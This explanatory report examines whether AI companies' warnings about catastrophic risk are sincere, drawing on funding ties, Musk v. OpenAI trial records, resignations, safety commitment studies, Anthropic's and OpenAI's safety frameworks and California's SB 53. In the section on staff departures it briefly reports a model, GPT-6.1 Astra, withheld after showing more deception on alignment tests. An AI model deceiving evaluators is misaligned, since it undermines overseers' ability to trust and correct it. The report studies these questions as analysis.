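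The writer Ben Hoffman calculated that the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), he argued that OpenAI was getting both money and a respected safety funder's support for its claim to be a safety project. On this view, the grant affected what the public heard even if OpenAI never changed its own statements, because the funder had in effect vouched for the company.

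Years later a critic asked what the board seat had achieved. Moskovitz replied that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the grant, and would probably have raised money and set up its for-profit arm sooner. Another commenter thought this underestimated the effect of $30 million, because AI research depends partly on luck and a richer laboratory can pay for more failed experiments before one succeeds. Outsiders can't easily check the benefits, because confidentiality agreements cover at least some of what happened.

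In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky agreed that OpenAI had added to the speed and hype of AI, which left less time to prepare, but thought it had also set some important precedents. He had left OpenAI's board in 2021 because of a conflict of interest, after his wife helped to found Anthropic, and had recommended Helen Toner for a seat. Some defenders of the grant therefore think it was sensible and that the mistake was losing the board seats it bought, as happened when Toner left after Altman's return.

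Karnofsky's wife is now president of Anthropic. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares he was exposed to. That makes his case for a pause more credible, although he would lose money only if people acted on his advice.

### Money and access from AI companies

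AI companies can also pay nonprofits directly. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, without saying that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch acknowledged the funding in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better on FrontierMath than any earlier model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems learned of the funding only in January 2025, when a LessWrong post drew attention to it.

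OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and that Epoch was keeping back a separate set that OpenAI could not see. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said Epoch's contract had barred disclosure until around o3's launch, and conceded that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians.

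FrontierMath measures ability rather than danger, and nobody showed that OpenAI's money had changed Epoch's statements about risk. But the contract did change which facts Epoch could tell people, which matters for an organisation that publishes data for others to rely on. Coefficient Giving has since renewed its funding of Epoch with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave in the previous four, so Epoch should need less money from companies.

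Groups that test models for dangerous abilities depend on AI companies for access, even if they take no money from them. The company decides how early they see a model, how long they can test it and how much they learn about its safeguards. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may fear getting less access next time. The company has a reason to tolerate some criticism, since nobody will trust an evaluator that only praises. But outsiders can't tell from a mild report whether the model did well or the evaluator held back. The employee-level access that Amodei promised outside evaluators in September 2026 would let them learn more, but they would also have more access to lose.

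The largest sums come from shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion when The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* described other nonprofits' doubts about the foundation's independence. Most of that wealth is on paper. In an early round, the foundation gave $40.5 million to groups working on civic engagement and job training, an amount the head of a Californian foundation called embarrassingly small. It calls its safety grants "AI resilience", a phrase that covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's effect on young people. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads that work. To fit the foundation's framing, an applicant worried about extinction would probably learn to describe the worry as a problem of resilience.

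Some of the philanthropists have company shares too. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 and promised that any returns would go to his charitable work. In 2025 he transferred the stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He therefore can't profit from it personally. But if the charity still holds the shares, it has more to give away when Anthropic does well, and some of the groups it supports are supposed to criticise Anthropic.

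Money from Anthropic's founders and staff could soon exceed all of this. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that every co-founder had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. At the November offering price, his pledge alone would be worth nearly $16 billion, or about 16 years of Coefficient Giving's AI grants at the 2026 rate. Much of the pledged money may go to other causes, but if even a tenth went to AI safety, many groups that assess Anthropic would rely on people whose wealth came from the company.

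### How one could tell selection from influence

No published study appears to have measured whether grants change what AI safety groups say about risk. A researcher could compare each group's statements before and after its first large grant, as *Hall of Mirrors* did for nonprofits commenting on regulations. The study would also need to include groups that received no grant over the same period, because the whole field has become more alarmed as AI has improved. Otherwise the researcher would attribute to the grant a change caused by the Hugging Face incident or a new model.

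The best comparison would be between funded organisations and applicants that the funder narrowly rejected. The two groups are similar in most ways, so a difference in their statements about risk that appeared after the grants would suggest that funding caused it. Only the funder knows which applicants it narrowly rejected, but it could give researchers the list in confidence.

Changes in Good Ventures' policy offer another way to test whether funding affects what groups say. It stopped funding research on the moral status of AI in 2024 and became open to funding it again in October 2025. If groups stopped mentioning the subject after the first decision and returned to it after the second, that would suggest influence. Researchers would still have to distinguish groups that hid their opinions from groups that could no longer afford to study the question. They could do this by reading what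 each group's staff wrote under their own names between the two decisions.

A few organisations were warning about AI before Open Philanthropy funded them, which suggests that it selected groups that already held these views rather than changing what they said. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had been giving such warnings for years before Open Philanthropy granted it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, described the foundation as aligned with the institute's mission and its money as unrestricted. MIRI was also warning about AI before Open Philanthropy existed. Newer groups are harder to classify because many have had the funder's money since they began, so they have no earlier statements to compare.

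When some groups avoid the largest funder, others can become more dependent on it. According to Habryka, METR and the Alignment Research Center mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest, and so took much of what other donors had to give. A study comparing them with Open Philanthropy's grantees would have to allow for the likelihood that the groups able to refuse its money were the ones other donors admired most.

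An anonymous survey would be cheaper than any of these. Researchers could ask staff at funded groups whether they had softened or sharpened a public statement with a donor in mind, and what they would have written if their funding had been secure for five years. Some would misremember or flatter themselves. But the survey could reveal sentences deleted before publication, which comparing published statements cannot do.

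## What do private records and departing staff reveal?

Lawsuits sometimes reveal what an organisation's leaders wrote privately. Comparing those records with the leaders' public statements is the most direct way to find out whether they believe what they say about risk. Researchers have already done this for an oil company.

### The ExxonMobil comparison

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and their merged company, ExxonMobil. The documents ranged from internal memos to advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion columns) in The New York Times. ExxonMobil had accused journalists of cherry-picking its papers and challenged the public to read them all. Supran and Oreskes took up the challenge and included the publications the company had offered in its defence.

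One of the two researchers coded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that climate change was real and human-caused, serious, and solvable. To check the coding, both researchers separately read 36 randomly chosen documents, and they agreed on the overall position of 89% of them on whether climate change was real and human-caused. They counted the company's doubts that the world was warming as reasonable up to 1990, and its doubts that people were causing the warming as reasonable up to 1995, because the UN's climate panel first reached those conclusions in those years.

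| Type of document | Number | Acknowledged that climate change is real and human-caused (of those taking a position) | Doubted that it was solvable (of all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 32 | 80% | 9% |
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 83% | 3% |
| Other publications | 47 | 66% | 19% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 12% | 64% |

Of the advertorials that took a position on the first point, 81% expressed doubt. The 80% for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for early doubts. Without it, only 17% simply acknowledged the science and 61% mixed acknowledgement with doubt, but that still means 78% accepted it at least in part, compared with 19% of the advertorials. Most of the internal documents are older than the advertorials, but Supran and Oreskes found the same pattern when they compared only overlapping years. They also found a communications plan from 1988–89 that aimed to "emphasize the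 uncertainty" in the science, which is better evidence of intent than the percentages.

ExxonMobil publicly played down the danger of climate change, which its own scientists accepted. The leaders of an AI company with insincere warnings would do the reverse, talking about extinction in essays and testimony but ignoring or mocking the idea in messages to people they had no need to impress. The most damning evidence would be a plan to stress extinction because it pleased investors or lawmakers. If the leaders are as worried in private as in public, they probably believe the warning. But that wouldn't show what their priorities are, since Exxon's managers understood the climate science and went on selling oil.

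### Altman's pitch to Musk

The largest set of private records from an AI company comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, of betraying its non-profit mission. By then he had a rival company, xAI.

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI, and wrote that safety "should be a first-class requirement". PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes this email and Musk's reply, "Agree on all". Altman also suggested that researchers' financial rewards should not depend on what they built, to reduce conflicts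 of interest. Emails that OpenAI published show that in November he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

These emails match Altman's public warning about superhuman AI that year. But he was writing to Musk, a potential donor who already feared AI. Fortune (2026) reported that they had spent weeks discussing their fears about who would control AI. Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's origins to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist".

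Altman pitched safety to Musk, knowing that Musk was frightened of AI. A founder who cared only about Musk's money could have written much the same emails, so they are weak evidence of Altman's beliefs. His public warning before OpenAI existed is somewhat better evidence.

The June email also shows Altman timing a risk statement. He and Musk had been discussing a public letter about regulating AI, and Altman suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way, then releasing the letter with the message that his new work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. This fits the definition of a strategic warning, although Altman may have believed everything in the letter.

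### What the founders wrote about openness

OpenAI's founders told the public that they wanted to spread AI as widely as possible. In January 2016 Musk forwarded them a warning that publishing everything could make AI more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who later became chief scientist, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to general AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

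The founders were therefore more cautious in private than their public ideal suggested. Two months later, Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at Wired magazine that disclosed part of their private thinking. He wrote that OpenAI was giving away its research for now and might later hold back dangerous technology, but he did not mention recruitment.

If the founders had voiced concern about safety only to impress outsiders, Sutskever would have had little reason to raise it in a private discussion of strategy. But the policy would also let OpenAI keep valuable research from its competitors, so the motive could have been commercial.

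### Control and money

By the summer of 2017 the founders believed they needed far more money for computing and began negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and control at the start. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told him and Altman that this structure could leave Musk with absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI). They admitted they had not pressed the point earlier because the prospect of financial return had driven their decisions. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk ended the talks within minutes and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to remaining a non-profit.

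This email is better evidence than Altman's pitch because its senders embarrassed themselves and risked losing their largest donor. By their own account, they had put money ahead of their concern about who would control AGI, and then changed course. But refusing Musk also left them in charge, so they may simply have wanted to run the laboratory. Altman told the court that one reason for starting OpenAI was to keep any one person from controlling AGI, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

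Musk's motives are open to the same doubt. He presented himself in court as a guardian of AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that he had accepted a for-profit company when he expected to control it, Axios reported. According to Bloomberg Government, Altman testified that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk suggested passing it to his children.

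The founders also discussed extinction while arranging the business. According to notes of a September 2017 call, which OpenAI released in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Sutskever suggested that the new entity's mission could be to minimise existential risk by building friendly AGI. Musk insisted on the same call that they must not lose the "moral high ground". In a January 2018 email to the other founders, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". He wrote that OpenAI should put more effort into safety to keep it, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

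Brockman seems to have valued safety work both for itself and for what it did for OpenAI's reputation. We cannot tell from his email which mattered more to him, and Musk, whose support he still wanted, was one of its readers.

### Brockman's journal

Brockman wrote his journal only for himself, so he had less reason to impress anyone in it. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" in September 2017, though PC Gamer dates the document to August. In November he wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the non-profit. He added that if three months later they turned it into a b-corp, a for-profit company with a social purpose, "then it was a lie".

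Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the journal in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial. She wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive Musk about the non-profit, according to a passage of her order reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). She left the question of whether he had deceived anyone for the trial.

OpenAI answered that Musk's lawyers had cherry-picked the entries, and published longer extracts. In these, Brockman's remark that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit" reads as a reason not to convert it without Musk, though on its own it had sounded more like a confession. OpenAI also said that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms for committing to the non-profit, and that Musk knew they preferred a for-profit company. But OpenAI's version, which is also incomplete, still includes Brockman's prediction that Musk's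 story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him".

The journal is good evidence that Brockman wanted to become very rich, and his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial. The journal also shows him worrying about what he could honestly tell a donor. The published extracts hardly mention the dangers of AI. This could mean that money and control mattered more to him that autumn, but the lawyers were arguing about the non-profit and chose extracts relevant to that dispute.

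### What the court decided, and who chose the evidence

The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict on 18 May was advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only questions about the time limits. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise or enriched themselves unlawfully, and it was not asked to decide whether they feared AI.

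Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", The Free Press Journal reported. How far profit motivated OpenAI's change of legal form is still disputed, according to *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), an AP analysis published by AM 870 The Answer. Musk wrote in 2018 that competing with Google would take "billions per year immediately". Founders who cared only about safety would also have needed that money if they thought safety required them to lead AI development.

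The public saw only selected parts of the records. Musk's side released passages that made his co-founders look greedy and dishonest, and OpenAI released passages that made Musk look eager for control. No published study appears to have coded the trial exhibits as Supran and Oreskes coded ExxonMobil's documents, so outsiders have to rely on quotations that each side chose to help its case.

The selection of released documents is modest evidence that the founders believed their warnings. Musk's lawyers could search the founders' emails, texts and notes. A message in which Altman or Brockman laughed at the danger they had described to Musk would have helped the lawyers, because it would have supported his claim that they tricked him into donating. PC Gamer's writer read nearly all the released documents and thought Musk had a point about the non-profit, but his account includes no such message.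 The evidence concerns one company, mostly in its early years, and people who hold a cynical opinion may not write it down.

### Staff who resigned

No comparable collection of messages from Anthropic's founders has become public. Its staff are the main source on what people there say in private, although they can misremember and they have their own interests.

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he claimed that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press. "I hear the same people express fear privately", Axios quoted him as saying. He also told Wired that his colleagues at Anthropic spoke of "endgame" and "crunch time", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. If he is right, the public warnings understate what these people believe, whereas we would expect the warnings to overstate it if they had invented the danger to sell AI.

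Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Someone who wanted only to damage Anthropic would probably have left that out. But he had been there for just four months, so he may have missed a good deal, and he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make the company cut corners.

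Leaving cost Coxon money. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own their first shares outright, and he would have reached that point around the time of the company's share sale in November. He pointed out that, with no shares, he had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's value. He did gain an audience, with more than 125 million views of his post, and people with his experience can find other work. Still, a researcher who didn't believe in the danger would have had an obvious reason to wait two more months.

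Anthropic said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Coxon's testimony doesn't directly contradict this, since he was mostly predicting how competition would affect the company.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier models and helped write the company's rules for deciding whether a model is too risky to release. On 3 October he published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had quit. He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that failures become more serious as models become more capable, and that developers should work more like nuclear power plants, with slower planning and several layers of protection. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* summarises the essay.

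Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that Robinson blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. Overconfidence is a different charge from insincerity, since leaders can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still be too confident that their own company will prevent it.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. On 28 September, it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did poorly on alignment tests and showed more deception. This supports OpenAI's claim that it sometimes holds back models, but Robinson's complaint was about how the company works between such decisions.

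Robinson hired a public relations firm, which he disclosed, so he clearly wanted people to notice the essay. After three and a half years, he may have kept some OpenAI shares. If so, resigning cost him less than it cost Coxon, but he had more to lose than Coxon did from an essay that hurt the company.

### Staff who stayed

The Anthropic researchers who answered Coxon in public kept their jobs. Hubinger put the extinction risk above 10%, which he described as a personal judgement, and added that current models do not pose that threat. His admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence is stronger evidence of sincerity than his estimate, because a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to want a senior researcher to say that.

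Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that people can't easily check by themselves. He wrote that developers think their technology could cause extinction, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If executives had made up the danger for outsiders, we would expect the people closest to them to be less worried than junior staff. Senior people also see more of the unreleased models and the company's plans.

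But Marks was giving his impression and cited no survey figures. Anthropic's founders worried about AI before they started the company, and they may have hired and promoted people who agreed with them. This would produce the pattern he described even if senior staff knew nothing that their juniors didn't. Researchers at such a company might also find it easier to admit that they are afraid than that they doubt the danger. Hubinger and Marks probably risked less by speaking than an employee would at a company whose leaders dismiss the subject.

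Satisfied employees rarely post about their employer's safety practices, and people who resign for reasons unrelated to safety rarely make the news. Some critics may also stay quiet to protect their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the dismissals were justified, but they may have made other staff more careful about what they share. Axios' reporters said they had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. That sample is broader than a few resignations, but it still includes only people willing to talk to reporters.

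If Coxon or Robinson had heard his bosses privately dismiss the danger as nonsense, he would have had good reason to reveal it, because the story would have made him famous and badly damaged the company he had left. Coxon reported that his bosses privately believed the danger was real, and Robinson complained of overconfidence. Their accounts make it less likely that the warnings are pure invention, but both men thought the companies were not acting on them properly.

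Yoshua Bengio concluded from the dispute that employees who put safety first should resign, and he urged them to do so in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October. Many of them would lose shares and influence over the models, so resigning would be better evidence of their priorities than signing an open letter. Staying is harder to interpret, since one employee may stay for the money and another because they believe, as Hubinger seems to, that the work is safer with them there. If many of the most worried people leave, the remaining staff will sound calmer, and outsiders could mistake that for a sign that AI has become safer.

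## Have companies kept their safety promises, and can anyone hold them to these?

Outsiders can check whether a company kept its promises without knowing what its leaders privately believe. Promises that have become expensive to keep are the most informative.

### The promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that these 16 companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024.

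The commitments were too vague to check directly. One mentions "protecting children" without explaining what a company should do. The researchers therefore turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reported its model's limitations. They used only what the companies had published about themselves, including research papers, blog posts and safety reports. A company scored one point if this material showed it had done what the question asked, and zero if the researchers found too little evidence or none. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

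The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and none of the other ten scored above 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

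| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models' abilities, limitations and risks | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing safety information with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Testing models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges and educating the public | 35% |
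| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 23% |

The 92% figure is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. The eight that made them averaged 84%. The study's abstract gives an average of 17% for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let anyone who stole them run it. The 17% apparently comes from counting the data company Palantir as zero, although the table gives it full marks.

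Companies most reliably kept the promises that suited their business. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority.

### What a public scorecard misses

Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did. A developer could score zero for strict defences against theft by its own staff if it kept them secret, and another might get the point for describing mediocre ones in a blog post. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every detail of a company's security could help thieves. They also note that each question about weights was satisfied by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose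 more without much danger.

The method also rewards publicity. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had chosen to credit a useful step even if the company acted against it elsewhere. OpenAI leads Anthropic by one question out of 30, which is weak evidence of which company is more careful.

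A high score also doesn't show that the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing.

Companies can also avoid a promise by disputing what it covers. The original commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish their tests of powerful models.

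### Anthropic's promise to pause

The companies' own safety frameworks are more specific. They mainly govern which models a company may train and release, while some of the companies' other promises concern resources, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power for safety research. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it could not build those safeguards in time.

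Anthropic kept a demanding part of that promise. In May 2025 it activated the safeguards that its policy required for models that might help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It had to develop new filters to block dangerous requests and answers. But according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard in the same month that it had to meet it. The company no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. It argued, perhaps rightly, that criminals were more likely to trick a public model than to steal one, and that few employees could manage a theft.

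The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The clearest example is its approach to AI that could compress two years of progress in AI research into one. Anthropic promises that if it builds such a model, it will keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, examine the model's behaviour systematically, and publish a risk report reviewed by an outside expert. It thinks every developer should go further and make a strong case that even a hostile state could not steal and misuse the model, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "cannot commit" to meeting these industry-wide standards by itself.

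Anthropic still promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it clearly leads its competitors, it will wait until it can argue convincingly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead. If all its leading competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good. It makes no such promise for a close race against careless rivals, which is what people worried about a race fear most.

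Anthropic (2026) justified the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and that governments had moved slowly. It added that the strictest security standards might be impossible for any company to meet without government help. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

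In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund say they were unhappy with the revision at first but came to prefer it. They thought the old promise had been weaker than it looked. Since 2024, a footnote had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. The old policy also gave the company a reason to deny that a model was dangerous, since admitting it could mean an expensive delay. They would rather Anthropic be open about its limits than retain a promise it would not follow.

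But Williams and Freund also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Many people had believed the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Williams and Freund added that if the problem is competition, Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and led the revision, thought sufficient regulation was unlikely.

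Anthropic did not strictly break its promise, because it changed the policy openly before reaching the levels where it expected the safeguards to become impractical. But a promise binds a company only weakly if the company can rewrite it before it becomes hard to keep. The revision shows that Anthropic chose keeping up with its rivals over an unconditional promise to pause when the two seemed likely to conflict. Its leaders would answer that keeping up is how they make AI safer.

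Anthropic has since strengthened some parts of the policy and weakened others. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the policy doesn't cover. It also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its directors, demand an outside review of a risk report. In July it stopped giving the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead, because some information was highly sensitive and the company was growing.

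The July version also clarified that AI that greatly speeds up research does not cross the threshold if overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture runaway improvement, which is a reasonable aim, but the change could also delay when the company's strongest commitments apply.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The new version allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

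OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. If a competitor's chatbot will give anyone instructions for a weapon, blocking the same instructions in ChatGPT achieves less. But if every developer adopted the clause and one of them released a system with very weak safeguards, the others could weaken theirs to just above that level, and the least careful company would in effect set the standard for the industry. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the condition.

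Gary Marcus, who later called the companies' talk of a slowdown marketing, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI was signalling that none of its safety statements were "carved in stone". Other experts welcomed the revision for its clearer categories of risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (ones given extra training for a particular purpose), but was still glad that OpenAI had updated the framework.

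OpenAI may also find it hard to confirm what a rival has done. In November 2026 Altman said he did not know whether Anthropic's approach was safe. If he knows that little about his closest competitor, OpenAI would struggle to show that its own safeguards were still stronger. Its duty to announce any reduction in safeguards would at least let outsiders see when it had used the clause.

### Do the companies that warn more behave better?

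The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known comparison of developers' safety practices. It also campaigns on the issue, and in 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the latest edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, using evidence collected up to 3 June. One of the experts, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, and another, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that sponsored California's AI safety law.

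A panel like this may mark the whole industry harshly, but it has less obvious reason to favour one company over another, so the order of the companies is more useful than their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

The table compares the ranking with the institute's notes on how each company talked about extreme risks up to late 2025. It also includes the White House study's scores for the companies that took part.

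| Company | Public talk of extreme risk | Score on White House commitments | Place in the 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular, from the company and its leaders | 80% | 1st |
| OpenAI | Occasional, and milder by 2025 | 83% | 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | Regular from its leaders, rare from the company | 77% (Google) | 3rd |
| Meta | Rare | 67% | 4th |
| xAI | Frequent from Elon Musk, none from the company | Did not sign | 7th |
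| Mistral | Leaders play down the danger | Did not sign | 9th |

The three companies in the table whose chief executives signed the extinction statement in 2023 did better than Meta in both comparisons. Yann LeCun, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, called worries about existential risk "complete B.S." But the institute collected the leaders' statements as evidence for its reviewers, so a company may get a better grade partly because its leaders warn more about risk. The White House study doesn't have that problem, and Meta was only three questions out of 30 behind Google in it.

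Meta also rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI fell from fourth to seventh and failed. Musk has warned about AI since at least 2014 and told senators in 2023 that it might kill everyone, yet the institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. What a company's leaders say about extreme risk is at best a rough guide to how the company behaves.

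The index also lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that had weakened their commitments to pause. All four had gradually abandoned earlier bans on military uses of their AI. No company scored above C− on plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people, whatever its leaders had said about the danger. The institute recommended that OpenAI's executives lose the power to overrule the company's internal safety advisers.

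### What the law adds

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), also known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and lets the state penalise companies for breaking some of their promises. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and they must review it every year. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

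California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also bars frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their own frameworks, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Lawmakers exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

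The law makes it riskier for a company to lie about facts, such as whether it has tested a model for its ability to help make biological weapons. But the good-faith exemption will probably protect anyone who can give reasons for a forecast, such as an estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction. So although the law in principle covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance, it does much more to make companies' claims about their safeguards believable than to show whether their leaders are sincerely alarmed.

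The $1 million fine is small, equal to 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with these extra duties. A large developer would probably worry more about bad publicity or a court case that exposes private emails. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

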